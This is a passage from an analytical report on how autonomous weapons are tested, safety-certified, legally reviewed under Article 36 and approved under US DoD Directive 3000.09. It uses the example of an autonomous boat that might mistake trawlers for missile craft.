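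They therefore need 2,995 trials without an unintended engagement. At five trials a day and 250 working days a year, this takes about two years and five months. Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials needed.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

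A boat that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 90 percent chance of passing 100 trials in a row. At 95 percent confidence, 100 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent. Phoenix's perfect record has the same limitation. If Phoenix had completed 50 missions, a perfect record would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 percent.

A good weapon can also fail the test. A boat that fails once in 3,000 uses fails a third as often as the threshold allows, yet it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the testers can continue, but they then need about 4,740 trials in total with no second failure. They must set this rule before testing starts. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away the failure, fix something and still count the earlier trials.

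The total number of trials can mislead a commander about how reliable the autonomous boat is in a particular setting. If fishing boats were present in only 300 of the 2,995 trials, the absence of failures rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 100 near fishing boats. A commander who sends the autonomous boat into a crowded harbour should consider that figure.

Trials must also be independent. Suppose testers run 100 trials in each of 30 harbours, and whether the boat fails depends almost entirely on the harbour. The 3,000 trials then provide little more evidence than 30 would. Even if the boat never fails, the testers can only rule out failure rates above about one harbour in ten.

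Even one unintended engagement per 1,000 uses may be too many, because a navy that used such boats 10,000 times should expect ten.

### How a clean record goes out of date

This arithmetic assumes that the weapon will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in the trials. Suppose the boat never misidentifies a target in clear weather but does so in 5 percent of attacks in fog. If the testers go out only on clear days, it will pass every time. If one attack in ten takes place in fog once the boat is in use, it will misidentify the target in 0.5 percent of all attacks, five times the limit.

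An enemy makes this worse because he chooses conditions deliberately. If he finds a pattern of lights and radar reflectors that makes a ferry look like a missile craft, he can use it every night. The failure rate against that trick might be close to 100 percent, even if the trick never came up in 2,995 trials. Every boat in the fleet may run the same software, so he could fool them all at once. The Department of Defense counts spoofing and decoys as causes of failure, so testers cannot excuse an attack on the ferry by blaming the enemy.

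Retraining can have a similar effect even without an enemy. The trials measured the old software, and a model retrained on new pictures may recognise missile craft better but trawlers worse. Strictly, the count goes back to zero unless engineers can show that the change could not have affected the relevant behaviour. They can often show this for a small edit to ordinary code. It is much harder for a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, because retraining may change all of them.

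Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, call the wider problem the "lifecycle paradox". Armed forces buy vehicles and ships over decades, while the software and AI models on board need to change within days or hours. If a navy updated its boat's software every week and required 2,995 new trials each time, it would have to run about 428 trials a day.

Brutzman and Blais have proposed that the navy qualify unmanned vehicles much as it qualifies sailors, mission by mission. The idea is attractive because commanders already understand such qualifications. Unlike a sailor, however, a vehicle may have its recognition software replaced days after it qualifies. The qualification would therefore have to apply to a particular software version under stated conditions, and somebody would have to withdraw it when either changed.

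Engineers can reduce retesting by keeping some parts fixed. If a simple, separate program forbids attacks outside a marked area, they can retrain the camera's software without changing that program, and most of the evidence that the boundary works will still apply. They will need new evidence about who is likely to die inside the boundary.

### What a simulator can add

A simulator can run 2,995 attacks overnight, but those runs cannot by themselves replace the missing trials, because they establish the failure rate only in the simulator. If the modellers have left out the glare of the evening sun, even a million runs without a failure would not reveal that a camera fails to detect trawlers at sunset.

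Simulated failures are more useful than simulated successes. Diller and colleagues, for instance, learned from a failure in simulation alone that their drone should stay away from civilians, and would have learned much less from a pass. Engineers can therefore use a simulator to look for failures. They can vary the light, the sea and the angle of a trawler until an autonomous boat makes a mistake, then repeat the worst cases at sea to check whether the fault is real.

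Simulation and engineering analysis can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose they show that the boat can misidentify a target only when a trawler is nearby at dusk, and that these conditions occur in 1 percent of uses. To keep the overall failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the testers need to show only that the boat fails in fewer than one in ten of those cases. That takes 29 trials without a failure in those conditions, instead of 2,995 in random conditions. This reduction is valid only if the boat does not misidentify targets in other conditions and trawlers at dusk remain rare. An enemy can make the dangerous conditions common by putting to sea among the fishing fleet every evening.

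Before relying on such an argument, engineers have to validate the simulator itself. They might record a prediction of the distance at which the camera will recognise a trawler in a given light, then measure that distance at sea. Every trial yields such a measurement, even when the boat makes no mistake, so engineers can learn a good deal from a hundred trials about whether the simulator matches reality. They still cannot confirm directly that it gets the one-in-a-thousand case right, and validating it in calm daylight does not validate it for dusk.

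The same caution applies to methods from civilian industry. Sofia and colleagues want armed forces to adopt the continuous cycle that carmakers and others use, in which engineers model a system, test it in simulation, release it, monitor it and use what they learn in the next version. They work at fortiss, a Munich research institute that offers tools for this, so they have a stake in the idea. They acknowledge that researchers have yet to validate much of it under jamming, deception and attack. They schedule basic adversarial testing for 2026 and 2027, an open benchmark for robustness by 2029, and trials of the whole cycle under real operational conditions only by 2030.

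### Fewer people to check the tests

In the United States, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether major weapons have had adequate operational tests. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of embarrassing failures, including a mobile anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Under the directive, the office oversees standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, decides which data the services collect after the initial operational tests, and evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have had enough testing.

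In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its civilian staff and stop work that the law did not require or that others duplicated. He expected this to save more than $300 million a year and get weapons to the troops sooner. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that the office went from 94 employees to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and lost its contractor support. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100 civilian posts, which does not fit a starting staff of 94.

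The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in the first half of 2026 and published its findings in June. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had reduced the test office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its 2025 list. Staff told the auditors they had to take on more programmes. If all 46 people in the new structure were assessing weapons, each would have nearly four. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes the auditors' warning that weapons could now reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and survive.

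The office has also removed programmes from its list, 99 by POGO's count, including the Army's new rifle. The staff cuts may not explain all of these removals, since GAO cites several factors.

Oversight is weakest for weapons on the Pentagon's fast track for new capabilities, known as the middle tier of acquisition. The test office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. By February 2026 its oversight list included just 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Many of these weapons may have little autonomy, but an autonomous drone that a service wants quickly could easily take this route. The service would still have to test the drone under the directive, but it would largely be judging its own tests. The auditors have asked Congress to consider whether the law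 should expressly require the test office to oversee such programmes.

DOT&E's own *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, states that the office continued to ensure adequate testing and to provide rigorous, independent evaluations. Outsiders now have less to check this against, because on 30 July the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website, according to POGO, which has posted its own copies. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation.

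Storing test data is a less visible problem, but it may matter more for software that keeps changing, because engineers need last month's results to tell whether this month's version is worse at recognising trawlers. Much of the digital test data is in a repository run by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, and GAO has asked whether the department needs its own.

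## Safety certification and legal review

A weapon that tests well must still pass a safety review and a legal review before it enters service. Safety engineers judge how likely it is to harm people by accident, and lawyers determine whether its use would be lawful. A weapon can pass one review and fail the other. An autonomous boat that sinks every vessel in a crowded bay, as its owners intended, may have no safety fault, but using it there would be unlawful. A missile that sometimes explodes in its launcher is too dangerous to put aboard a crewed ship, even though it may be lawful.

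### How engineers rate a hazard

American autonomous weapons have to meet Military Standard 882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Engineers list the weapon's hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, damage to property or harm to the environment. They then rate each hazard by the severity and probability of the mishap.

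A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. Critical mishaps include permanent partial disability and injuries that may put at least three people in hospital. A marginal mishap might cost someone a day's work, and a negligible one not even that. Severity and probability together give the level of risk:

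| Probability | Example figures | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

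Suppose an armed boat could mistake a trawler for a missile craft and sink it. Somebody would probably die, so the mishap would be classed as "catastrophic". If testers ran 2,995 trials without the mishap, they could support a rate below 1 in 1,000, which would class the mishap as "remote" and the risk as "serious". To class the mishap as "improbable", they would need about three million such trials, which would take 2,400 years at five trials per working day. The risk would still be "medium", because a catastrophic hazard is never rated "low" unless designers eliminate it.

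The top category has no upper limit, so sinking a ferry with 300 passengers is no more severe on this scale than killing one fisherman. An engineer who relied on the table alone would have no reason to work harder to prevent the sinking.

The department also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. The best is to choose a design that removes the hazard, and the next best is to change the design so that the mishap is rarer or less severe. Engineered safeguards, such as a device that interrupts a launch, come third, followed by warnings to the crew. Procedures, training, signs and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on these alone when people could die. This ranking is in some tension with Directive 3000.09, under which the crew's procedures can be enough to make a homing missile semi-autonomous. Even then, a safety engineer should still look for a measure higher in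 the ranking.

The 2012 text already required engineers to consider harm to the public. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that a September 2023 revision explicitly added civilian harm in war and made its mitigation an example of the requirements that engineers must identify. The Pentagon plan behind the revision called for features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch or reduce the size of the explosion. The changes that Hales lists do not alter the risk table. They also preserve the distinction between civilian harm and a mishap. If a commander expects an attack to kill three civilians and decides that the military advantage justifies it, those deaths are civilian harm but hardly a mishap, and the law of war governs whether they were acceptable.

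### Software that can fire without a person

The department considers the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of similar pumps, but the department does not accept historical data as a basis for estimating software failure. For software, engineers therefore start with severity and how much control the software has over the hardware. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes this as a unique feature of the standard.

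Take the part of the boat's software that identifies a missile craft and launches a missile at it, with nobody able to intervene:

1. The mishap is a launch at the wrong vessel. It could kill people, so its severity is catastrophic, category 1.
2. The software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can detect a mistake and step in before the harm occurs. This puts it in software control category 1, "autonomous".
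3. The department's matrix combines the two into a software criticality index, or SwCI. Control category 1 and catastrophic severity give SwCI 1, the most demanding.
4. For SwCI 1 the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth testing specifically for safety.

The index measures how much work the software needs, so SwCI 1 does not mean that the design is unacceptable. Other arrangements on the same boat would give different results:

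| What the software does | Control category | Index if people could die | What engineers must analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches with no possibility of intervention | 1, autonomous | SwCI 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code |
| Launches, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene | 2, semi-autonomous | SwCI 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code |
| Prepares a launch that a person must complete, with redundant safeguards | 3, redundant fault tolerant | SwCI 2 | Requirements, architecture, design |
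| Gives an operator information, but she need not act to avoid a mishap | 4, influential | SwCI 3 | Requirements, architecture |

All four categories also need in-depth safety testing. A fifth category, software with no effect on safety, needs no such analysis or testing.

Having a person supervise the boat's weapon does not reduce the work, since categories 1 and 2 both lead to SwCI 1. This seems right, because a supervisor may notice a mistake too late. Requiring a person to complete the launch removes the need to analyze the code, but only if the boat also has independent safeguards against each dangerous condition. An officer who presses a button because the software prompts her to is a poor substitute for those safeguards.

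Software that only proposes targets is harder to classify, but the safer reading puts it in a stricter category than "influential", even though an officer makes the decision. The department reserves "influential" for software that produces "safety-related" information, and elsewhere defines "safety-related" as covering only marginal or negligible mishaps, whereas a wrong entry on a target list can kill people. The matrix, however, has an index for influential software with catastrophic consequences, so the definitions and the matrix do not quite agree.

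These labels do not match the classes in Directive 3000.09 either, so the meaning of "semi-autonomous" depends on the document. The directive's classes depend mainly on who selects the target, while the software categories depend on whether anyone or anything can prevent a mishap. A boat that attacks while an operator watches is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but its launch software may be semi-autonomous under the safety standard. A missile fired at a ship that an officer chose is a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive, but its guidance software may be autonomous under the standard if nobody can stop it after launch.

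### Analysing code that nobody wrote

The most demanding task for SwCI 1 is code analysis, which is a sensible requirement for ordinary programs. An engineer can find the line that permits a launch, trace the conditions leading to it and check that none is missing. In a neural network that recognises ships, the readable code mostly multiplies and adds numbers. Whether the network classifies a vessel as a missile craft depends on millions of values learned in training. The department counts data as part of software, so a programme cannot leave those values out on the ground that they are not code. But an engineer cannot determine by reading them whether the network recognises a trawler at dusk.

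A 2023 presentation to the NDIA, an American defence industry association, noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. An earlier briefing to the NDIA listed six areas of unmanned-system safety with no meaningful guidance or policy, including AI, the verification of autonomous functions, and "fail safe autonomy". After that briefing, the Department of Defense updated its advice in the *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), partly to support the armed services' safety reviews. A working group has planned a successor to the standard, 882F.

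If a programme cannot complete the SwCI 1 tasks, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then decide, in writing, whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. This is a good default for a weapon that relies on a neural network, because it refers the problem to a senior official and does not let engineers treat an uninformative analysis as a pass. It works only if the engineers admit that the analysis was uninformative. A service may also approve its own version of the matrix. The department advises that any such version demand at least as much work, but this advice is in a non-mandatory appendix.

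### Who signs for the remaining risk

Engineers seldom remove every hazard from a weapon, so someone must accept the remaining risks before people are exposed to them. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the programme manager may accept medium and low risks. Serious risks must be accepted at the level of the programme executive officer, who typically oversees several programmes. Only the acquisition executive of the armed service, or of the whole department, may accept high risks. A representative of the weapon's users takes part throughout and must formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

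Formal risk acceptance assigns responsibility more clearly than most steps in a weapon's life. The government must keep the system description and the documents supporting each risk acceptance for as long as the system exists. If an autonomous boat sinks a trawler, an investigator should be able to find out who accepted that risk, for which version of the boat, and on what evidence.

The level of risk determines who can accept it, and that level can depend on how engineers express probability. The department lets them use probability per firing, per hour of operation, per year of service and other measures. Suppose the boat attacks the wrong vessel once in every 2,000 attacks, and makes one attack per 1,000 hours at sea. The probability per attack makes the mishap remote and the risk serious, so the decision goes to the programme executive officer. The probability per hour is 1 in two million,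 which makes the mishap improbable and the risk medium, so the programme manager, who also answers for cost and schedule, could accept it. Programmes must document the numerical definitions they use, so a careful reviewer can catch this if she checks them.

The fishermen have no representative in the process. The user representative speaks for the sailors who will operate the boat. Those sailors may reasonably want a weapon that fires readily, because an enemy will shoot at them.

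### A drone that is fit to fly

Aircraft go through a separate airworthiness certification, which covers whether a design can take off, fly and land safely within approved limits. Military authorities also apply it to unmanned aircraft, because a drone that loses control can fall on a town or hit an airliner. For each type of aircraft, they draw up a certification basis, which lists the criteria it has to meet.

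The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) tells programme offices how the service expects them to adapt this list when AI supports a safety-critical function. It concentrates on the computer and software section of the military airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C. For example, if a learned program helps a drone avoid other aircraft, its developers will have to show that it does so reliably.

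None of this establishes that the drone attacks the right targets. Airworthiness engineers examine weapons chiefly to make sure that carrying and releasing them will not damage the aircraft. A drone that flies and releases its bomb without fault meets those criteria even if the bomb destroys a bus. A certificate for the boat that covered its hull, engines and collision avoidance would leave the same gap. It could even be misleading, because a boat that is excellent at detecting a trawler and steering around it may still be bad at telling the trawler from a missile craft.

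Certifying a drone's flight software and targeting software separately can also leave a gap. If the targeting software can steer the drone, a mistaken attack begins as a manoeuvre that the flight software carries out correctly. The flight engineers see an aircraft under full control, and the targeting engineers may have tested recognition without considering what else the drone would fly past on the way, so somebody has to examine the two systems together. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024) argues that the objectives of safety certification have not changed, but that engineers need different hazard analyses because equipment risks and operating risks, which they used to analyse separately, are merging.

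### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances" by the protocol or any other international law that binds that state. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, describe this as a practical obligation to prevent the use of unlawful weapons.

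A state that buys a finished weapon has the same duty as the state that built it. This matters for autonomous weapons because the buyer may know much less than the manufacturer about the training data, the failures in testing and the conditions in which the software works badly. A buyer can usually measure the effects of a foreign shell itself, but it may need the seller's help to find out when a recognition program fails.

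The treaty does not specify who should carry out the review, what evidence they need or what form the review should take. *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites the ICRC's commentary on the protocol for the view that states must set up internal procedures and that other parties may ask about them. But no outside body approves the result, so the government that wants the weapon also decides whether it is lawful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines who must review weapons that use AI and what they must review.

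The vast majority of states are parties to the protocol, according to the ICRC, but the United States is not. *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law* notes that it remains contentious whether the duty also binds non-parties as customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The thin record of compliance weakens the case that it does. The ICRC describes only a limited number of states as known to have review procedures. By April 2016, six had briefly outlined theirs in the international talks on autonomous weapons, according to Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision. Other states may review weapons without publicising it, and a state that buys few weapons has little to review. Still, most of the more than 170 states that have accepted the obligation have given outsiders no way to tell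 whether they meet it.

Partly for this reason, campaigners and a few governments have doubted that better national reviews are the best response to autonomous weapons. Reviews can work well in a country with experienced lawyers, good test data and a willingness to reject weapons its generals want, but they offer little protection from a country that has none of these.

### American, British and Australian reviews

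The United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974, three years before states adopted Additional Protocol I. The Department of Defense requires a legal review whenever it intends to acquire, procure or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Lawyers must check the weapon against all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. If an autonomous weapon also needs senior approval, they complete a preliminary review before formal development and a further review before the weapon enters service.

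The American military manual directs reviewers to three main questions about the law of war: whether the weapon is designed to cause needless suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that a specific rule prohibits. A boat that fires ordinary missiles raises no concern about needless suffering, and no treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class. The remaining question is whether the boat is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could direct it at a specific military objective. This is hard to prove, because a boat that can reliably attack warships in empty ocean is not inherently indiscriminate, even if it would be dangerous in a harbour. Reviewers should therefore also record any legal restrictions on where and how forces may use it.

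Britain and Australia are parties to the protocol, so treaty law requires them to review weapons. The British Ministry of Defence published an account of its procedure in 2016. Military lawyers at its doctrine centre review a weapon at several stages of procurement. They consider both existing law and how the law of war is likely to develop. Looking ahead is valuable for an autonomous weapon because it may stay in service for decades and governments have been discussing new rules for more than ten years.

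Lundgren and Wood report that Britain softened its narrow definition of autonomy in 2022, but that its doctrine still stated that it had no "armed autonomous aircraft systems" and did not intend to develop any. How Britain defines autonomy can affect what ministers say in Parliament, but it should not affect legal review, because Article 36 covers every new weapon regardless of how a state classifies it.

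Australia put more weight on what happens after the review. In 2019 it described a "system of control" to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, in which the legal review is one safeguard among many. The others include design, testing, training, the orders for a particular operation and an evaluation afterwards. This is a realistic account of how armed forces limit a weapon's use, but each group of officials may be tempted to assume that another will deal with the difficult question. If the reviewers leave the boat's use in crowded harbours for the commander to judge, and the commander takes their approval to mean that it is safe there, nobody will have checked whether it is.

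### How predictable a lawful weapon must be

Lawyers can assess a new bullet largely from its physical effects, which are much the same everywhere, but the effects of an autonomous weapon depend on what it encounters. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2015) concluded that reviews of such weapons need complex procedures to test performance and evaluate the risk of losing control, and that these take considerable money and technical skill. It saw this as a strong reason for states to cooperate and share information. States could share methods fairly easily, but they will be much less willing to share results, because a list of the conditions in which an autonomous boat mistakes trawlers for warships would be very useful to an enemy.

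Even when test results are good, reviewers have no legal failure rate to compare them with. Armies lawfully fire unguided shells, many of which miss, so a weapon is not unlawful merely because it sometimes fails. Suppose the boat wrongly identifies one civilian vessel in 500 as a missile craft. If it meets ten civilian vessels per patrol in open ocean, it will average one mistake every 50 patrols. If it meets 1,000 a day off a busy port, it will average two mistakes a day. A lawyer who knew the error rate but not where the boat would patrol could not give a useful answer about whether its use would be lawful.

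The reviewer could approve the boat for the open ocean but not for the port. Article 36 allows this because it covers weapons that would be unlawful only in some circumstances. States generally understand the duty to review a weapon as applying to its normal or expected use, so she need not imagine every way someone might misuse the boat. But if commanders expect to fight near ports, using the boat there is an expected use, and leaving ports out of the review would defeat its purpose.

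To judge whether the boat is predictable enough, a reviewer needs good evidence about the kinds of vessel it will attack, the limits within which it will do so and how often it will be wrong. The reviewer does not need to know in advance each vessel it will attack. Nobody can foresee that, and if they could, there would be little need for autonomy.

### Software that changes after approval

A weapon that learns while in use poses the most serious problem. Lundgren and Wood consider a weapon that rewrites its own programming unlawful, but they object to including such learning in the definition of an autonomous weapon, because that would make every autonomous weapon unlawful by definition. Engineers can avoid the problem by freezing the software before each mission, which is possible with most recognition programs.

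Freezing the boat's recognition software during a mission does not stop it from changing between missions. If engineers retrain it every week on new pictures, the version that goes to sea may be months newer than the one the lawyers reviewed. The Department of Defense requires a legal review of an intended modification, but does not state in Directive 3000.09 how large a change has to be to count. Reviewing every corrected typing error would be absurd, but if every update is treated as routine, many small changes could take the boat's behaviour a long way from what the lawyers approved.

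A workable answer is for the reviewers to approve limits on later updates along with the current version. They might require every later version to tell trawlers from missile craft at least as well as the approved one, in each kind of weather and on pictures its developers have never seen. An update that met this requirement could go ahead with a record of the results, but one that added a new type of target would return to the lawyers whatever its scores. Each update must be compared with the version originally reviewed, because comparing it only with the previous one would allow gradual decline.

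The programme office must keep looking for safety hazards throughout the weapon's life and consider changes to its software, users and missions. If it discovers a new hazard, or finds that an old one is worse than it thought, the proper official must accept the risk again. The services must also monitor changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. These duties go beyond reviewing modifications. For example, if a navy moves an unchanged boat from the ocean to a crowded strait, the old evidence may no longer apply.

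### The weapon or the way people use it

In the case of the strait, it is unclear what the lawyers are supposed to approve. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a system by itself will rarely show whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more. The same is true of a rifle, but a lawyer reviewing a rifle can leave distinction and proportionality to the person who aims it. An autonomous boat carries out part of that work itself, so its reviewers have to examine how it identifies targets, when it breaks off an attack and what it does under uncertainty.

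The reviewers still cannot decide in advance whether a particular attack will be proportionate, because they do not know what military value sinking a given missile craft will have or who will be near it. That judgement remains with the commander. Article 82 of the protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to her, and an adviser can examine the actual plan, the chart and the expected civilian traffic. But the adviser often lacks technical knowledge. The adviser may not know that the boat's camera performs badly in fog, and the reviewers who read the test reports will not be there to point it out.

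The review should therefore state the conditions under which the boat is approved. If the lawyers assumed that it would stay at least 20 miles from any port and would not attack in fog, the commander and her adviser need those conditions in plain words. A planner can write the distance from port into the mission plan as a constraint, and the boat can check it against its position. The fog condition is harder to enforce, because the boat would have to rely on a camera impaired by the fog to detect that visibility is too poor for an attack.

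## Senior approval of autonomous weapons in the United States

In the United States, some autonomous weapons need approval from senior Department of Defense officials in addition to the usual tests and reviews for new weapons. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding.

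Three senior officials must all approve a weapon before development and again before fielding, so any one of them can stop it. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

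Formal development of the largest programmes starts at "Milestone B", when the department commits to full engineering work. For other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review. Engineers may therefore have flown a prototype before the officials see the proposal. Fielding includes any operational use, even of a prototype, so a service needs the second approval before it sends an experimental drone to fight.

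### Which weapons are exempt

The department provides a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the review. A weapon avoids it if an earlier approval already covers it, or if its intended use is one of four exempt kinds:

| Exempt use | The operator's role | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to be autonomous | Selects the targets | No special limit |
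| Local defence of bases, ships and vehicles with people in them, against urgent or massed attacks | Supervises and can intervene | Materiel |
| Defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations | Supervises and can intervene | Materiel |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming | None required | Materiel |

"Materiel" means equipment, as opposed to people. An exempt weapon must still go through testing and legal review, and its design must allow for human judgement.

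The service that wants a weapon makes the first decision about whether the weapon is exempt, because the services submit weapons for approval. The department wants its acquisition rules to require a written record of that decision. The service can also consult the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members come from the department's policy, legal, testing, AI and other offices. But the group advises on exemptions only when a service asks, so it may never hear of a weapon that a service has wrongly classed as exempt.

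### A gun that defends a ship

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Kathleen Hicks, who signed the 2023 directive as deputy secretary, cited Phalanx as an example of autonomy the military had used for decades, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Suppose the Navy proposed such a gun today. A destroyer's radar detects four missiles 9 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second, which leaves 30 seconds. If an officer needs 10 seconds to check and approve each shot, she needs 40 seconds for all four, and the last missile hits the ship. The gun therefore has to select its own targets, which makes it an autonomous weapon. It is still exempt from senior approval because an operator can stop it, its targets are missiles, the attack is urgent and the ship has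 a crew.

If the Navy wanted to use the same gun against vehicles on shore, it would need senior approval, because that would not be defending the ship. If it mounted the gun on an unmanned boat, the third exemption would probably apply, which is looser because the attack need not be urgent or massed and the defence need not be local. A fishing boat that came too close could arguably count as a materiel target, even though shooting at it would kill the people on board. The law of war would still protect them and an operator would have to be watching, but the three officials might never have examined how the gun distinguishes a fishing boat from an attacker.

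### A drone that hunts missile launchers

Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that searches 400 square kilometres of desert for up to two hours, looking for one model of mobile missile launcher, and dives on the first one it finds. An officer chooses the model, the area and the time. The drone is an autonomous weapon because it selects which launcher to attack, and none of the exemptions applies. Adding a supervisor would not make it exempt, because supervised weapons that use lethal force are exempt only when used for defence.

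The Air Force could avoid the review by having the drone send an operator a picture of each launcher and wait for her to select it. The drone would lose that exemption if the Air Force added a second mode in which it attacked without waiting for the operator whenever the enemy jammed its radio.

At the two reviews, the officials would have to verify the following:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
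|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, tactics and training allow it |
| Time and area | The drone is designed to finish within the limits, break off or ask an operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
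| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour |
| AI principles | Plans are in place to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a further review |

Before fielding, the officials must also verify that operators can understand the system and have adequate training.

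The risk to non-targets is the item that matters most to a family living beside a launcher. The officials must consider it explicitly before development, when nobody yet knows how well the drone will recognise a house. It is not listed separately for the review before fielding, when test results exist. The general items on testing and the law of war should lead officials to consider it again, but listing it separately would be safer.

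The officials must also verify that tests have assessed the drone's reliability, but the department sets no minimum score. If the drone mistakes one lorry in 200 for a launcher, they must decide whether that is good enough. An advantage of the procedure is that it assigns this decision about other people's lives to the holders of three particular offices.

Senior officials' decision depends on what the programme tells them. The department's AI principles, for example, require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive an order to stop, so its designers would have to show that it can stop by itself. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by Congress's watchdog in which officials said that military AI projects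 do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition. A programme's promise to follow the principles is therefore weak evidence that it will.

### Changes and waivers

If the officials approve the drone for the desert, a later version will need both reviews again when its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A version for use in cities would almost certainly need new approval, and so would one that also attacked fuel lorries.

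Retraining is harder to judge because many small updates can add up to a substantial difference, and the department gives no measure of "substantially" in the directive. The department requires a written record when a service claims one of the four exemptions, but not for a decision that an update is too small to need review. Like the lawyers, the officials could set limits on later updates when they approve the drone.

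If engineers turn an existing weapon, such as a missile, into an autonomous one, the new version also needs senior approval unless its intended use is exempt.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries. One person's decision then replaces both rounds of approval. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers, so drones sent into a war under a waiver might stay in use long after the emergency.

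A waiver covers only the senior review, so the department must still test the weapon and review its legality. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of every waiver.

### Why "human in the loop" is the wrong description

The directive does not require a human in the loop, but many people believe it does, and the department has encouraged this belief. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in June 2026 a department official said the department maintained in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The official was wrong about the directive, though the statement may be a fair description of what American forces do.

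The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The officer who sends out the drone exercises judgment when she decides to hunt that launcher, in that desert, for two hours. The directive does not generally require an operator to select each target or target group, which is what "in the loop" usually means. If an operator always had to select the target, the officials could never approve the drone, and there would be little reason for a review procedure.

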